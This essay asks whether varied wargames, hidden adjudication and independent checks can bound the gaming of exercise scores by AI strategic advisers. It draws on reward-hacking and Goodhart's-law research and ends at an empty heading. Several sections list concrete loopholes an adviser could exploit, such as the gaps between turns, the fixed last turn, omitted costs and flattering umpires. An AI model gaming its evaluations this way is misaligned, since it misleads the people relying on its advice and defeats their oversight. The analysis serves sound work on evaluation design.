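# Can Exercise Design Limit Gaming in AI Strategic Advice?

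## Strategic exercises, their scores and what a bound on gaming would mean

A strategic exercise is a simulated conflict or emergency in which participants decide what to do and someone works out the consequences. The two common kinds are the wargame and the tabletop exercise. Armed forces, emergency services and companies use them to train staff and try out plans, and researchers have begun to use AI systems as players. Exercises are one of the few ways to learn whether strategic advice from an AI system (the *adviser*) is any good before anyone acts on it. But if people select advice because it does well in exercises, some of it may do well only by exploiting the exercise. People who study wargames, statistics and machine learning disagree about whether careful design can put a limit on the resulting loss.

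### Wargames and tabletop exercises

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), no single definition of wargaming is generally accepted. Its working definition is a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* adds that no actual forces take part, which distinguishes a wargame from a field training exercise.

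A tabletop exercise is looser. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, presents it as a guided discussion of a simulated emergency. In the basic form, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In more advanced forms, a facilitator introduces prewritten messages that change the scenario. A game usually has two or more competing teams and rules for determining the results of their decisions.

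In most wargames, the designers write a scenario with a starting situation and each side's aims and resources. Players take roles, such as fleet commander or foreign minister, on a side, which by convention is blue for friendly forces and red for the opponent. A control team runs the game and plays everyone else. Play usually goes in turns, each covering a set period of game time. The sides submit their moves, an *adjudicator* determines the results, and the players choose their next moves based on the new situation. Afterwards, analysts study what the players did and why.

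In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham describe a recent set of 26 wargames about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, run by the Washington think tank CSIS. The designers explained the models behind the games in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). One model calculated which merchant ships were available, another how many got through, and another how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy, especially its electricity. Each turn covered a week, for up to 20 weeks. In 19 of the games the designers fixed how far each side would escalate; in five others the players chose. In one game, China attacked offshore, and American and Taiwanese forces escorted the convoys. Electricity fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level and then recovered, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost.

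There has been no real blockade of Taiwan to compare this with, which is the main reason for playing. Even after a real crisis, a government sees only what followed from the choices it made. At the CSIS launch, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that officials credit a deterrence strategy with success because an attack has not come, but that little research goes into why it has not. An exercise lets people try other choices, and try them several times. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with leading Britain to rework its mobilisation plans.

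### Who decides what a move achieves

Forms of adjudication differ in how much they leave to judgment. *Rigid* adjudication settles every result by fixed rules, as in chess. In *free* adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment, which the U.S. Naval War College likens to judging an art show. *Semi-rigid* adjudication starts from the rules, but the umpire can modify or overrule them. The UK Ministry of Defence also lists *consensual* adjudication, in which players and umpires settle the outcome by collective opinion.

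Adjudication can also be open, where the two sides meet and talk the results through, or closed, where a separate team determines the results without the players. (The term "open game" is separate and means that all players have the same information.) Closed adjudication is weaker than *hidden* adjudication, in which the organisers keep the rules, the criteria or the judges' identities from the adviser. Players excluded from closed adjudication may still know the rules thoroughly.

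The Naval War College often uses free adjudication, because strategic and operational games depend more on expert judgment than on strict rules. Much of an exercise's verdict on a strategy is therefore expert opinion. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that common methods fail on novel problems, such as a regional nuclear conflict, partly because designers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, warn that people tend to accept a computer model's ruling without question, and that players facing an algorithm may try to "beat the machine". AI referees are already in use, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026), by the founder of a wargaming consultancy, applies traditional adjudication practice to evaluations that AI systems judge. The form of adjudication matters a good deal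 for gaming, because an adviser may find a loophole in a fixed rulebook that works every time, or can learn to flatter a human umpire's tastes.

### From verdicts to scores

An *exercise score* is any result of an exercise, whether a number or a verdict, that someone uses to rate or select advice. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame benchmark for language models, includes a simple one, the share of games won. Its agent played 13 scenarios against stock red and blue opponents, and its average win rate per scenario ranged from 0.05 to 0.65. In one scenario, the agent lost every game against the red opponent and won every game against the blue one, so its average of 0.50 reflects the set-up at least as much as the agent's ability.

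Professional wargamers distrust such numbers. Elizabeth Bartels, then a RAND analyst, told sponsors in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) that a wargame is the wrong tool if they want a number as the answer. Testers can check a model of a tank's speed against a real tank, but they have no comparable way to validate human decisions in a future war. She therefore advised people to use wargames to learn, since they are good at exposing a plan's weak points, and not to prove things. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) likewise treats the models inside a game as devices for moving play along, unsuited to measuring whether a player succeeded. It also points out that a score can leave out what matters most. A scenario may include the goal of defeating one country but not the goal of avoiding war with another, so a player can "win" by starting a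 global war.

Choosing AI advice by its exercise score goes against this counsel, but the temptation is easy to understand. An AI system can draft thousands of plans, and somebody has to pick one. The practical stakes are also rising. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested leading models in simulated nuclear crises, notes that militaries already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support.

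### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, which often occur together.

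*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the true goal plus a random error, then selecting the highest score also selects for a large error. The top-scoring plan in a wargame probably had lucky dice rolls or a lenient umpire as well as some merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and regards this variant as the easiest to beat, since a tester who knows how noisy the score is can adjust it downward. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that some gap between the score and the goal remains with any inexact measure.

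*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. For example, in a convoy game, a plan to supply an island almost entirely by air would rely on a part of the game that its designers had only sketched. Weuve and colleagues list a similar failure, in which a crude air-combat model that is adequate for a game about logistics determines the results of a game about air combat.

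In *causal* Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the scoring models that developers use to train language models, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring model learns to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if wargame umpires have noticed that sound plans come with long logistics annexes, an adviser can lengthen the annex without improving the logistics.

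*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party that deliberately manipulates the measure to serve its own aims. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer playing NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute to thirty-second turns. He knew from this change that missiles were on the way, and only then turned on his radars and fired. He was playing to win a game designed to teach him naval tactics. Machines find such loopholes too. In the early 1980s, the program Eurisko won a fleet-design tournament with fleets no human would have entered.

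### A blockade, ten exercises and one plan

Suppose a hostile navy blockades an island, and a friendly government asks an AI adviser how to respond. The adviser drafts many plans, some using escorted convoys, others an airlift, strikes on the blockading ships or a negotiated inspection scheme. Each plan is played out and scored in ten exercises, and the government receives the one with the highest average score.

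The *true quality* of a plan is how well it would serve in the real blockade, measured on the same scale as the exercise score. The *Goodhart effect* is the selected plan's exercise score minus its true quality. If the selected plan scores 80 and its true quality is 65, the effect is 15 points. An *exploit* is a feature of a plan that raises its score without changing its true quality. If the exercises check for interceptions only at the end of each weekly turn, a plan could schedule every crossing for midweek and lose no ships in the exercise.

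The ten exercises form an *ensemble*. Averaging over them reduces a *private error*, which affects only one exercise, such as one umpire's bias toward convoys. It does not reduce an error *shared* by all ten, such as using weekly turns or ignoring the risk of a wider war.

The size of the Goodhart effect depends on the *search effort*, meaning the number of plans tried or the length of the adviser's training against the score. Suppose the drafts' true quality and the error in their averaged scores are independent and normally distributed on an open-ended scale, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. The variance of the scores is then 100 + 25 = 125. Error accounts for a fifth of that variance and, on average, a fifth of the top-scoring draft's lead in score over the typical draft.

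| Plans tried | Winner's expected lead in score | Part that is error (Goodhart effect) | Part that is true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.0 | 5.6 | 22.4 |
| 10,000 | 43.1 | 8.6 | 34.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.4 | 10.9 | 43.5 |

The Goodhart effect grows slowly, and the chosen plan keeps getting better, so a growing effect does not prove that more search does harm. This conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that such errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality has, very large errors are more common than very high quality, and among the top-scoring plans a higher score goes with lower true quality. Exploits may well produce errors of this kind, since one loophole can be worth more marks than any honest improvement.

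Four kinds of safeguard might limit gaming. *Varied games* differ in scenario, rules, opponents and designers, so a trick that works in one may fail in another. *Hidden adjudication* withholds the details the adviser would need to tailor a plan to its judges. *Randomization* chooses the scenario, rules or judges by lot, ideally after the adviser has committed itself. *Cross-checks* compare the verdict with other evidence, and they count as an *outside check* only if the errors in that evidence do not come from the same source as the exercises' errors.

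### Three meanings of "bound"

A bound on gaming is a limit on the Goodhart effect, but the word covers three different claims.

A *bound at a given search effort* holds for a stated amount of search and may rise with more searching. In the table, the expected effect stays below 6 points for 100 plans and below 9 for 10,000. These limits apply to the average effect, so a single selection can be worse.

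A *bound at any search effort* holds however hard the adviser searches. The bell-curve example has no such bound, because the effect keeps growing slowly as the adviser searches harder. A closed scale has one automatically. If marks and true quality both run from 0 to 100, the gap between them can't exceed 100. But a bound that large is useless to the government, because the plan it accepts might still be worth nothing. A useful bound must be smaller than the differences between plans that the government cares about.

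A *verifiable bound* is one whose size testers can establish from evidence available to them. The arithmetic above assumed an error of 5 points, but real testers would have to estimate it. Comparing the ten exercises with one another reveals only private errors. To detect shared errors, testers would have to compare the scores with true quality, which nobody can observe, or with a good outside check. A bound can therefore exist even when nobody can establish its size.

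Much of the disagreement about exercise safeguards depends on which of these claims people mean. A wargamer who trusts varied games usually has a modest number of plans in mind and is claiming a limit at that level of effort. A critic who replies that all human-built games must share some exploit is denying that a limit holds at every level of effort, but the wargamer may never have claimed that one does. Those who would rather restrict the search assume that the effect grows with effort, and want to stop before it grows large. All of them could accept the same table and still disagree about whether any tester could fill it in for a real adviser. A government deciding how far to rely on the blockade plan would need those figures.

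## The case that varied exercises and independent checks keep gaming small

Wargamers have long distrusted the result of any single game, and they usually seek another result to compare it with. The argument for doing the same with AI advice is that if a plan must do well in varied exercises and then pass independent checks, exploits can account for only a small part of its score. Parts of this argument appear in military handbooks, in writing by enthusiasts for AI-run games, and in work by analysts at the research organisation RAND. These sources mostly address human error and uncertain futures, not an adviser that games its tests, and they rarely promise a numerical limit. Probability theory gives such a limit, but only under important conditions.

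### Comparing verdicts

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) covers games in which sides compete to change what people believe and do. Nobody has a reliable formula for such effects, so adjudicators rely heavily on opinion, and false lessons are a serious risk. The handbook advises designers to adjudicate with several techniques and compare the results, which builds confidence where they agree and shows the range of possible outcomes where they differ. It also recommends short, repeated games with a rotation of players and adjudicators, and a red team (people whose job is to attack a plan or a judgment) to challenge the adjudication. It then advises organisers to check the game's assumptions and outputs, mostly through analyses other than wargames.

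In the blockade example, the government could judge the same convoys using a rulebook, an experienced naval officer and a panel of shipping experts. Suppose no ships sink under the rulebook, because every crossing falls between its weekly checks, while the officer and the panel each judge that about thirty would sink. Comparing these results would direct the government to the gap between checks that the plan exploits.

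This kind of comparison takes work. One of the ministry's examples is iWarrior, a game that Australian defence scientists designed to cover cyber operations, electronic warfare and influence. Its adjudicators combined automatic results with their own judgments, and the designers found it very difficult to coordinate and track information across the teams.

Analysts can also cross-check their interpretation of a game. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants. Analysts fed game data to an AI system, kept its findings apart from their own, and compared the two. Analysts who had already read the AI's findings might have repeated its mistakes. However, both sets of findings came from the same game, so the comparison could expose a faulty analysis but not a fault in the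 game that affected both.

### Shared and private error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging over several judges helps. They studied panels of AI judges that score the answers of language models, but the arithmetic applies equally to a set of exercises. Write the score that a plan receives in one exercise as

score = true quality + shared error + private error.

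Both errors vary from plan to plan. An exercise may also add the same number of points to every plan's score, which inflates the winner's score but cannot change which plan wins. The figures below are for exercises that do not do this.

Suppose there are J exercises, and the total error in each has variance σ². The correlation between the errors of any two exercises, ρ, is the shared part of that variance. It is 0 if all error is private and 1 if all error is shared. Averaging leaves the shared variance, ρσ², as it was. The sum of J independent private errors has J times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so the private variance falls to (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The variance of the average error, v, is therefore

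v = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

With σ = 1, ten exercises reduce v from 1 to 0.1 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten exercises reduce v only to 0.37, which is slightly worse than three independent exercises would achieve. Adding more exercises with the same correlation could not bring v below 0.3.

If a plan's true quality is five points lower than the testers think and its shared error is five points higher, every exercise gives the same score as it would if the testers were right. The position therefore needs independent checks as well as varied exercises.

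### Choosing the best of many plans

The government receives the plan with the highest average score, and that plan's error cannot exceed the largest error among all K plans. Any limit on the largest error therefore also limits the Goodhart effect, which Afrin and Shihab call overstatement.

They assume that each plan's average error has tails no thicker than those of a bell curve with variance v. (Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian.) Then, for any positive number λ, the expected value of e raised to the power λ × error is at most e^(λ²v/2). The largest error belongs to one of the K plans, so its exponential is no greater than the sum of all K exponentials, and the expected value of that sum is at most K × e^(λ²v/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

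expected largest error ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

expected Goodhart effect ≤ √(2v ln K).

For 1,000 plans, ln K is about 6.9, so the limit is 3.7σ for one exercise, 1.2σ for ten exercises with independent errors, and 2.3σ for ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Here σ is the standard deviation of one exercise's error. If σ is 10 points, the limits are 37, 12 and 23 points.

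These limits are cautious because they allow for the winner being the plan with the largest error. Usually a plan wins partly through luck and partly on merit. The last two columns below show what to expect if true quality also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the errors.

| Exercises | Variance of average error | Limit on expected Goodhart effect | Expected Goodhart effect | Winner's true quality, above the typical plan |
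|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten, correlation 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Ten, independent errors | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The best of the 1,000 plans would have an expected true quality of 3.2. The government gets close to that quality with ten independent exercises, but loses almost a third of it with only one. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates (up to 32), the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the limit.

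This limit depends on the number of plans searched, but it grows slowly. Going from a thousand plans to a million doubles ln K, which raises the limit by 41 percent, from 1.2 to 1.7 for the ten independent exercises. Better testing can offset a great deal of extra search. Ten exercises with a correlation of 0.3 have the same limit at about 130 million plans as a single exercise at 1,000.

Afrin and Shihab also give a version of the limit that holds for a single selection with a chosen probability. At 95 percent probability, that limit is 1.4 for ten independent exercises and 2.7 for ten correlated ones.

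### What the limit assumes

Exploits may well break the assumption about thin tails. A defender of varied exercises can answer that averaging also weakens loopholes that work in only one exercise. A trick that gains 60 points in one exercise out of ten adds only 6 to the average. If plans had to pass every exercise, the trick wouldn't help unless the plan also passed the other nine.

The limit also depends on stable calibration. The errors must keep an average of zero and the same spread for the plans the adviser actually proposes. Testers would normally estimate the errors on a sample of plans before the search begins, but an adviser that learns from its scores will drift towards the kinds of plan the exercises overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the limit still holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay calibrated given all earlier results. They warn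 that this condition can fail when a model trains against its judges. Rotating players and adjudicators, which the UK Ministry of Defence recommends so that a series of games covers more perspectives, may also help because the adviser has less time to learn any one umpire's tastes.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real AI judges. A small language model drafted up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and panels of one to five judges chose among them. On 120 test problems, the five-judge panel picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and the overstatement clearly fell. Only 41 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the drafts, so the judges could succeed on fewer than half of them. This supports the claim that averaging reduces overstatement in practice, but mathematics answers are far easier to mark than strategic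 plans.

### Making the exercises differ

Low correlation requires exercises that really differ, and these cost money. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts a typical analytical wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It argues that analysts using AI to write scenarios and play roles could run several games for the price of one, each with a different path to the crisis. Varying the path would guard against opening conditions that settle the result. If every game starts with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position, China will keep winning whatever the American plan.

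Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse, proposes using AI to run a scenario thousands of times while varying the starting conditions, the opponent's behaviour and the dice rolls. People would then play fewer, more careful games on the branches that matter most. Moorhouse cautions that AI adjudications can sound right and be wrong, so somebody still has to notice when an answer looks too convenient. AI also speeds up play. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a trial in which two groups of officer-students with AI support completed nine turns between them in under three hours, with hundreds of simulated chance outcomes in each turn. Teams without AI completed one or two turns each.

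Repeating an exercise many times does not make it varied, however. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare repeated runs of one AI model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong result. In terms of the formula, repetition averages out random variation but leaves the model's bias as shared error. They recommend varying the model's version, vendor and instructions, and calibrating the results against something outside the model.

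League and Dawson's own games suggest how much one design choice can matter. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war in the original set-up, and again when one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of its simulations. League and Dawson suspect that the structure of the games explains much of the difference, though they ran each set-up only a few times and cannot be sure. If they are right, a tester who used only one of these set-ups would have wrongly attributed the effects of the game's design to the players.

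Simulations that take little effort to repeat also let designers find loopholes before an adviser does. Chretien (2026), in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, turned a board game about military logistics into a computer simulation with AI help and ran 1,000 campaigns. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even across mountains. Later runs exposed "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Chretien traced each implausible result to a rule or an assumption, changed it and ran the campaigns again. Recognising the results as implausible took a retired army officer's knowledge of logistics, and a tester who only averaged the 1,000 campaigns would have left the faults in place.

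### Plans that hold up across many models

RAND's robust decision making makes varied testing part of choosing a plan. In the process described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), decision makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then model a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. The decision makers revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and the cycle repeats until they settle on a plan.

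A water agency in southern California used the method on a plan it had built around a best estimate of the future. In 120 of 200 plausible futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than estimated. The failures came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency chose to review the plan as conditions changed and to expand recycling and storage early, which cut the number of high-cost futures to 25.

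The same procedure can uncover exploits, because an exploit is an advantage that depends on some assumption in the exercise. The plan to send every convoy in midweek fails once the analysts vary when the exercise checks for interceptions. RAND's study of federal terrorism insurance shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. Two government bodies concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed that conclusion. RAND varied the assumption along with 16 other quantities and found that the programme saved money over a very wide range of cases.

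Robust decision making also changes what a plan must do to win. RAND's *Dune and Decisionmaking* (2025) describes a robust strategy as one that performs satisfactorily across many futures, which is different from having the highest average. Very high scores in three of ten exercises can raise a plan's average, but they don't make up for failure in the other seven if each exercise counts separately.

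Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) also applied the method to defence in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, using it to choose a mix of munitions. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, recommends it for national security policy generally, but warns that people can game a decision process by adding redundant data and model runs until other views no longer get a hearing. Popper wants analysis to reward diversity rather than repetition, a preference the variance formula also supports.

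### Several chances to catch an exploit

Each safeguard gives the testers another chance to notice an exploit and reject the plan, so the case for layering safeguards does not depend on averaging. The following figures are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose the government uses varied games, a red team and an outside check, and each catches 80 percent of exploits. If the three safeguards fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of exploits get past them all. Now suppose 5 percent of exploits always evade all three, perhaps because nobody involved has thought about the risk of a wider war. The safeguards still let through 0.8 percent of the remaining 95 percent, so the total is about 5.8 percent.

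A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would reduce the total only to 5.2 percent, while one that caught half of the stubborn exploits and no others would reduce it to 3.3 percent. Once a few safeguards are in place, the government gains more from a new kind of check than from another good check of a kind it already uses. Hiding the judging criteria from the adviser might be one new kind.

These percentages are shares of all exploits, not the chance that the winning plan contains one. If 100 of the adviser's 1,000 plans use exploits, fewer than one gets through on average when the safeguards are independent, and about six when the safeguards share the blind spot. Those six could well have the highest scores in the batch. Layered safeguards therefore work best when the adviser produces few exploits, or when honest plans can score about as well as the exploits that get through.

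### If errors are never independent

Critics object that the exercises' errors are never independent, because people with similar training build all of them. Defenders can accept this, because their argument does not need full independence. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten exercises still reduce the limit from 3.7 to 2.3. The correlation among real judges has to be measured.

They can also argue that varied exercises make it harder for an exploit to succeed. To game ten exercises instead of one, a plan needs either a separate loophole in each or a single loophole that works in all of them. If one plan in twenty happened to hit a loophole in any given exercise, and the loopholes were unrelated, only about one plan in ten trillion would hit all ten. An adviser that searches deliberately will do better than chance, but finding ten separate loopholes is still harder than finding one.

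As private loopholes lose their value, merit explains more of a high score. In the table's example, error makes up half of the winner's lead over the typical plan with one exercise, 27 percent with ten correlated exercises, and 9 percent with ten independent ones. If a plan keeps the island supplied whether turns last a day or a week, whether the umpire is an admiral or a shipping insurer, and whether the opponent is cautious or reckless, the simplest explanation is that the plan is good at supplying islands. That explanation is weaker if the designers all left out the same thing, such as the risk of a wider war, because a plan could then win all ten exercises by taking that risk.

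## The case that every human-built exercise shares exploitable features

Scoring a plan across ten different exercises limits what it can gain from a loophole in one of them, but doesn't help against a loophole they all share. Critics of exercise safeguards argue that shared loopholes always exist, because anyone who builds an exercise has to simplify war, and people tend to simplify it in the same ways.

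The premise is old among wargamers. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) points out that a perfect representation of war would be war itself, so every game is incomplete and defective "in some, possibly unknown, way". Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the U.S. Naval War College, was mainly concerned with false lessons people might draw in good faith.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why a search for high scores would find the defects. A powerful system that maximises an imperfect measure tends to select options that score above their true value, even if nobody meant it to cheat.

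Critics therefore deny that exercises can provide a useful bound at any level of search effort. The argument also gives reason to doubt that a bound can be verified, because designers cannot measure a defect they do not know about.

### Features that most exercises share

Weuve and colleagues catalogued wargame failures so that designers could prevent them. An AI adviser that searches for high scores could exploit many of these failures.

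Most exercises have a last turn, after which nothing counts. In an essay appended to a study by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel contrasts chess, which lasts until somebody wins, with US defence games, which run for a fixed few days or weeks. Some scenarios stop before the results of the players' actions appear. If the blockade exercises end after 20 weeks, a plan can use up the island's fuel reserve, run the tankers without maintenance and fire all the escorts' missiles by week 20. The island still has electricity when scoring stops, but the government has no reserve fuel or escort missiles left for week 21. Varying the length between 15 and 25 weeks would catch a plan timed for exactly week 20, but not one that neglects maintenance if the ships only start to fail after six months.

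Turns create gaps during a game as well as at its end. The midweek convoys exploit the gap between two weekly checks. Organisers create longer gaps when they run short of time and skip ahead to the phase they want to study. Rubel warns that they are then assuming many decisions that no player made. A plan could place its hardest step, such as persuading neighbouring countries to open their ports, in a period that organisers are likely to skip.

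In every exercise, players can also take only a limited list of actions, because someone must translate each decision into terms that the game's models can handle. Weuve and colleagues observe that play drifts towards whatever the models handle well. An adviser can favour moves with generous rules and rely on the opponent lacking moves that nobody wrote down. If no exercise lets the blockading navy sabotage the island's main gas terminal, sending all the fuel through that terminal looks efficient in all of them.

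Some recognised actions earn marks even though they are only steps towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which an agent can stay at a stepping stone or move on to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long period without any. Even a small reward for the stepping stone can then make staying there yield the highest average score. In the blockade, marks for each convoy that docks could favour running convoys indefinitely over negotiating an end to the blockade, which would make the convoys unnecessary.

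Adjudicators have to find a plan plausible for it to succeed, but they may find an impossible plan plausible. Rubel's essay describes umpires who let a marine brigade join up with its equipment at sea, although nobody had shown that this could be done. They judged the move too abstractly and skipped the logistics. An adviser that writes fluently can keep its plans equally abstract. Umpires with similar careers may also mark down a sound plan because it is unfamiliar, which makes it easier for a plan that exploits the exercise to win.

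Exercises leave out many costs, especially logistics, domestic politics and slow consequences. Weuve and colleagues mention players who assume that national leaders would approve a pre-emptive strike, when they probably would not. Such a player gets the military benefit of the strike without having to win political approval for it.

Finally, nobody in an exercise suffers the losses. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that no one can duplicate the strain on a commander who has to make decisions in combat. Players in the CSIS blockade game carried on after losing more than a hundred merchant ships, but real crews might refuse to sail after the first twenty losses. A plan that sacrifices ships and lives to keep the electricity on will beat a more careful plan unless the exercise penalizes those losses.

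Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that AI players make this problem worse. In her view, people treat a game as a test of survival and bring grudges and preferences to it, as real leaders do, while language models treat it as a task with an optimal output. She writes about AI systems as players, but ten exercises with AI opponents could all lack the same human reactions.

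Exercises can also share plain mistakes. Rubel's essay describes a large student game that used a RAND computer model called RSAS. After the commanders of friendly aircraft kept complaining about their results, the staff found that the model made tactical aircraft only 25 percent effective at night. Someone had written that rule years earlier, before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. Programmers seldom start from scratch, so several exercises can inherit the same outdated rule. If all ten blockade exercises used a similar figure for the blockading side's aircraft, convoys that sailed at night would do well in all ten.

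### What a search does to an omitted cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a score covers only some of the things people value. In their model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The score omits at least one attribute, and an AI system keeps changing the world to raise the score.

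They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The outcome may still be tolerable if the lowest possible value is not very bad. A further theorem gives two conditions under which full optimisation ends below any given level of value, however low. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens, for example, when each attribute has steadily diminishing returns. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

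For example, suppose the government has 100 units of effort to divide between supplying the island and keeping the war from spreading. Each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and true quality is the sum of the two. The exercises score only supply.

| Effort on supply | Effort on containing the war | Exercise score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
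| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As scores rise, the plans improve until the midpoint and then get worse, and the top-scoring plan is worse than the one in the first row. The damage here is limited because neglecting the wider war can lose at most the value of containing it. If neglect could lead to a nuclear exchange, the true quality in the last row would be far lower.

Exercises meet some of these conditions. They always omit something, and ships, money and attention are scarce enough to force trade-offs. They also omit the harm of a wider war, which could be very large. But the theorems describe a search that runs to its limit, and an adviser that drafts 1,000 plans may stop while score and quality are still rising together.

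Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. If the system must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in score is a real gain. The government could apply this by rejecting plans that fire first or draw down the fuel reserve, if it knows which omissions matter. The other remedy is to revise the score regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. Exercise organisers do revise their games, but they are in a weaker position because they see only the state of the game, while the people in the model see the actual state of the world before each revision.

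### Scores that rank some plans the wrong way round

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when raising a score can never make things worse under the true goal. They compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, and call a score *hackable* if it ranks one policy above another when the true goal ranks them the opposite way.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a score can safely leave things out as long as they matter less in total than any one thing it includes. On this principle, an exercise could safely ignore the cost of paperwork,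 but not the risk of a wider war.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable score that differs from the true goal always exists if the policies form a finite list and at least two of them behave differently. If policies can vary continuously, for instance by changing the probability of each action, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that rank them all equal.

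Suppose an exercise's score and the true goal agree on which plan is best and which is worst, and a lottery picks the best plan with some probability and otherwise picks the worst. Suppose also that a third plan has the same true quality as a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best plan, but the same score as a lottery with a 40 percent chance. A 50 percent lottery then has lower true quality than the third plan but a higher score, so the score is hackable. The score can be unhackable only if the two percentages match for every plan, which means it ranks plans exactly as the true goal does.

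A batch of 1,000 fixed plans is finite, so some safe score exists for it, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the exercise score is safe. Training an adviser by gradually adjusting the probability of each recommendation is closer to the continuous case. The proofs also assume that the score adds up rewards as events unfold, but a panel that judges the whole game at the end may not score it that way.

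Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A single misranked pair makes a score hackable, even if the difference is trivial or no search would find the pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the score and the true goal are correlated. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the score does worse on the true goal than the base policy. For the blockade, the base policy could be the plan that the government's own staff would write. If the adviser's winning plan scores 80 but has a true quality of 65, and the staff's plan has a true quality of 50, the government has overestimated the winning plan but still gains by using it.

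### Very large errors

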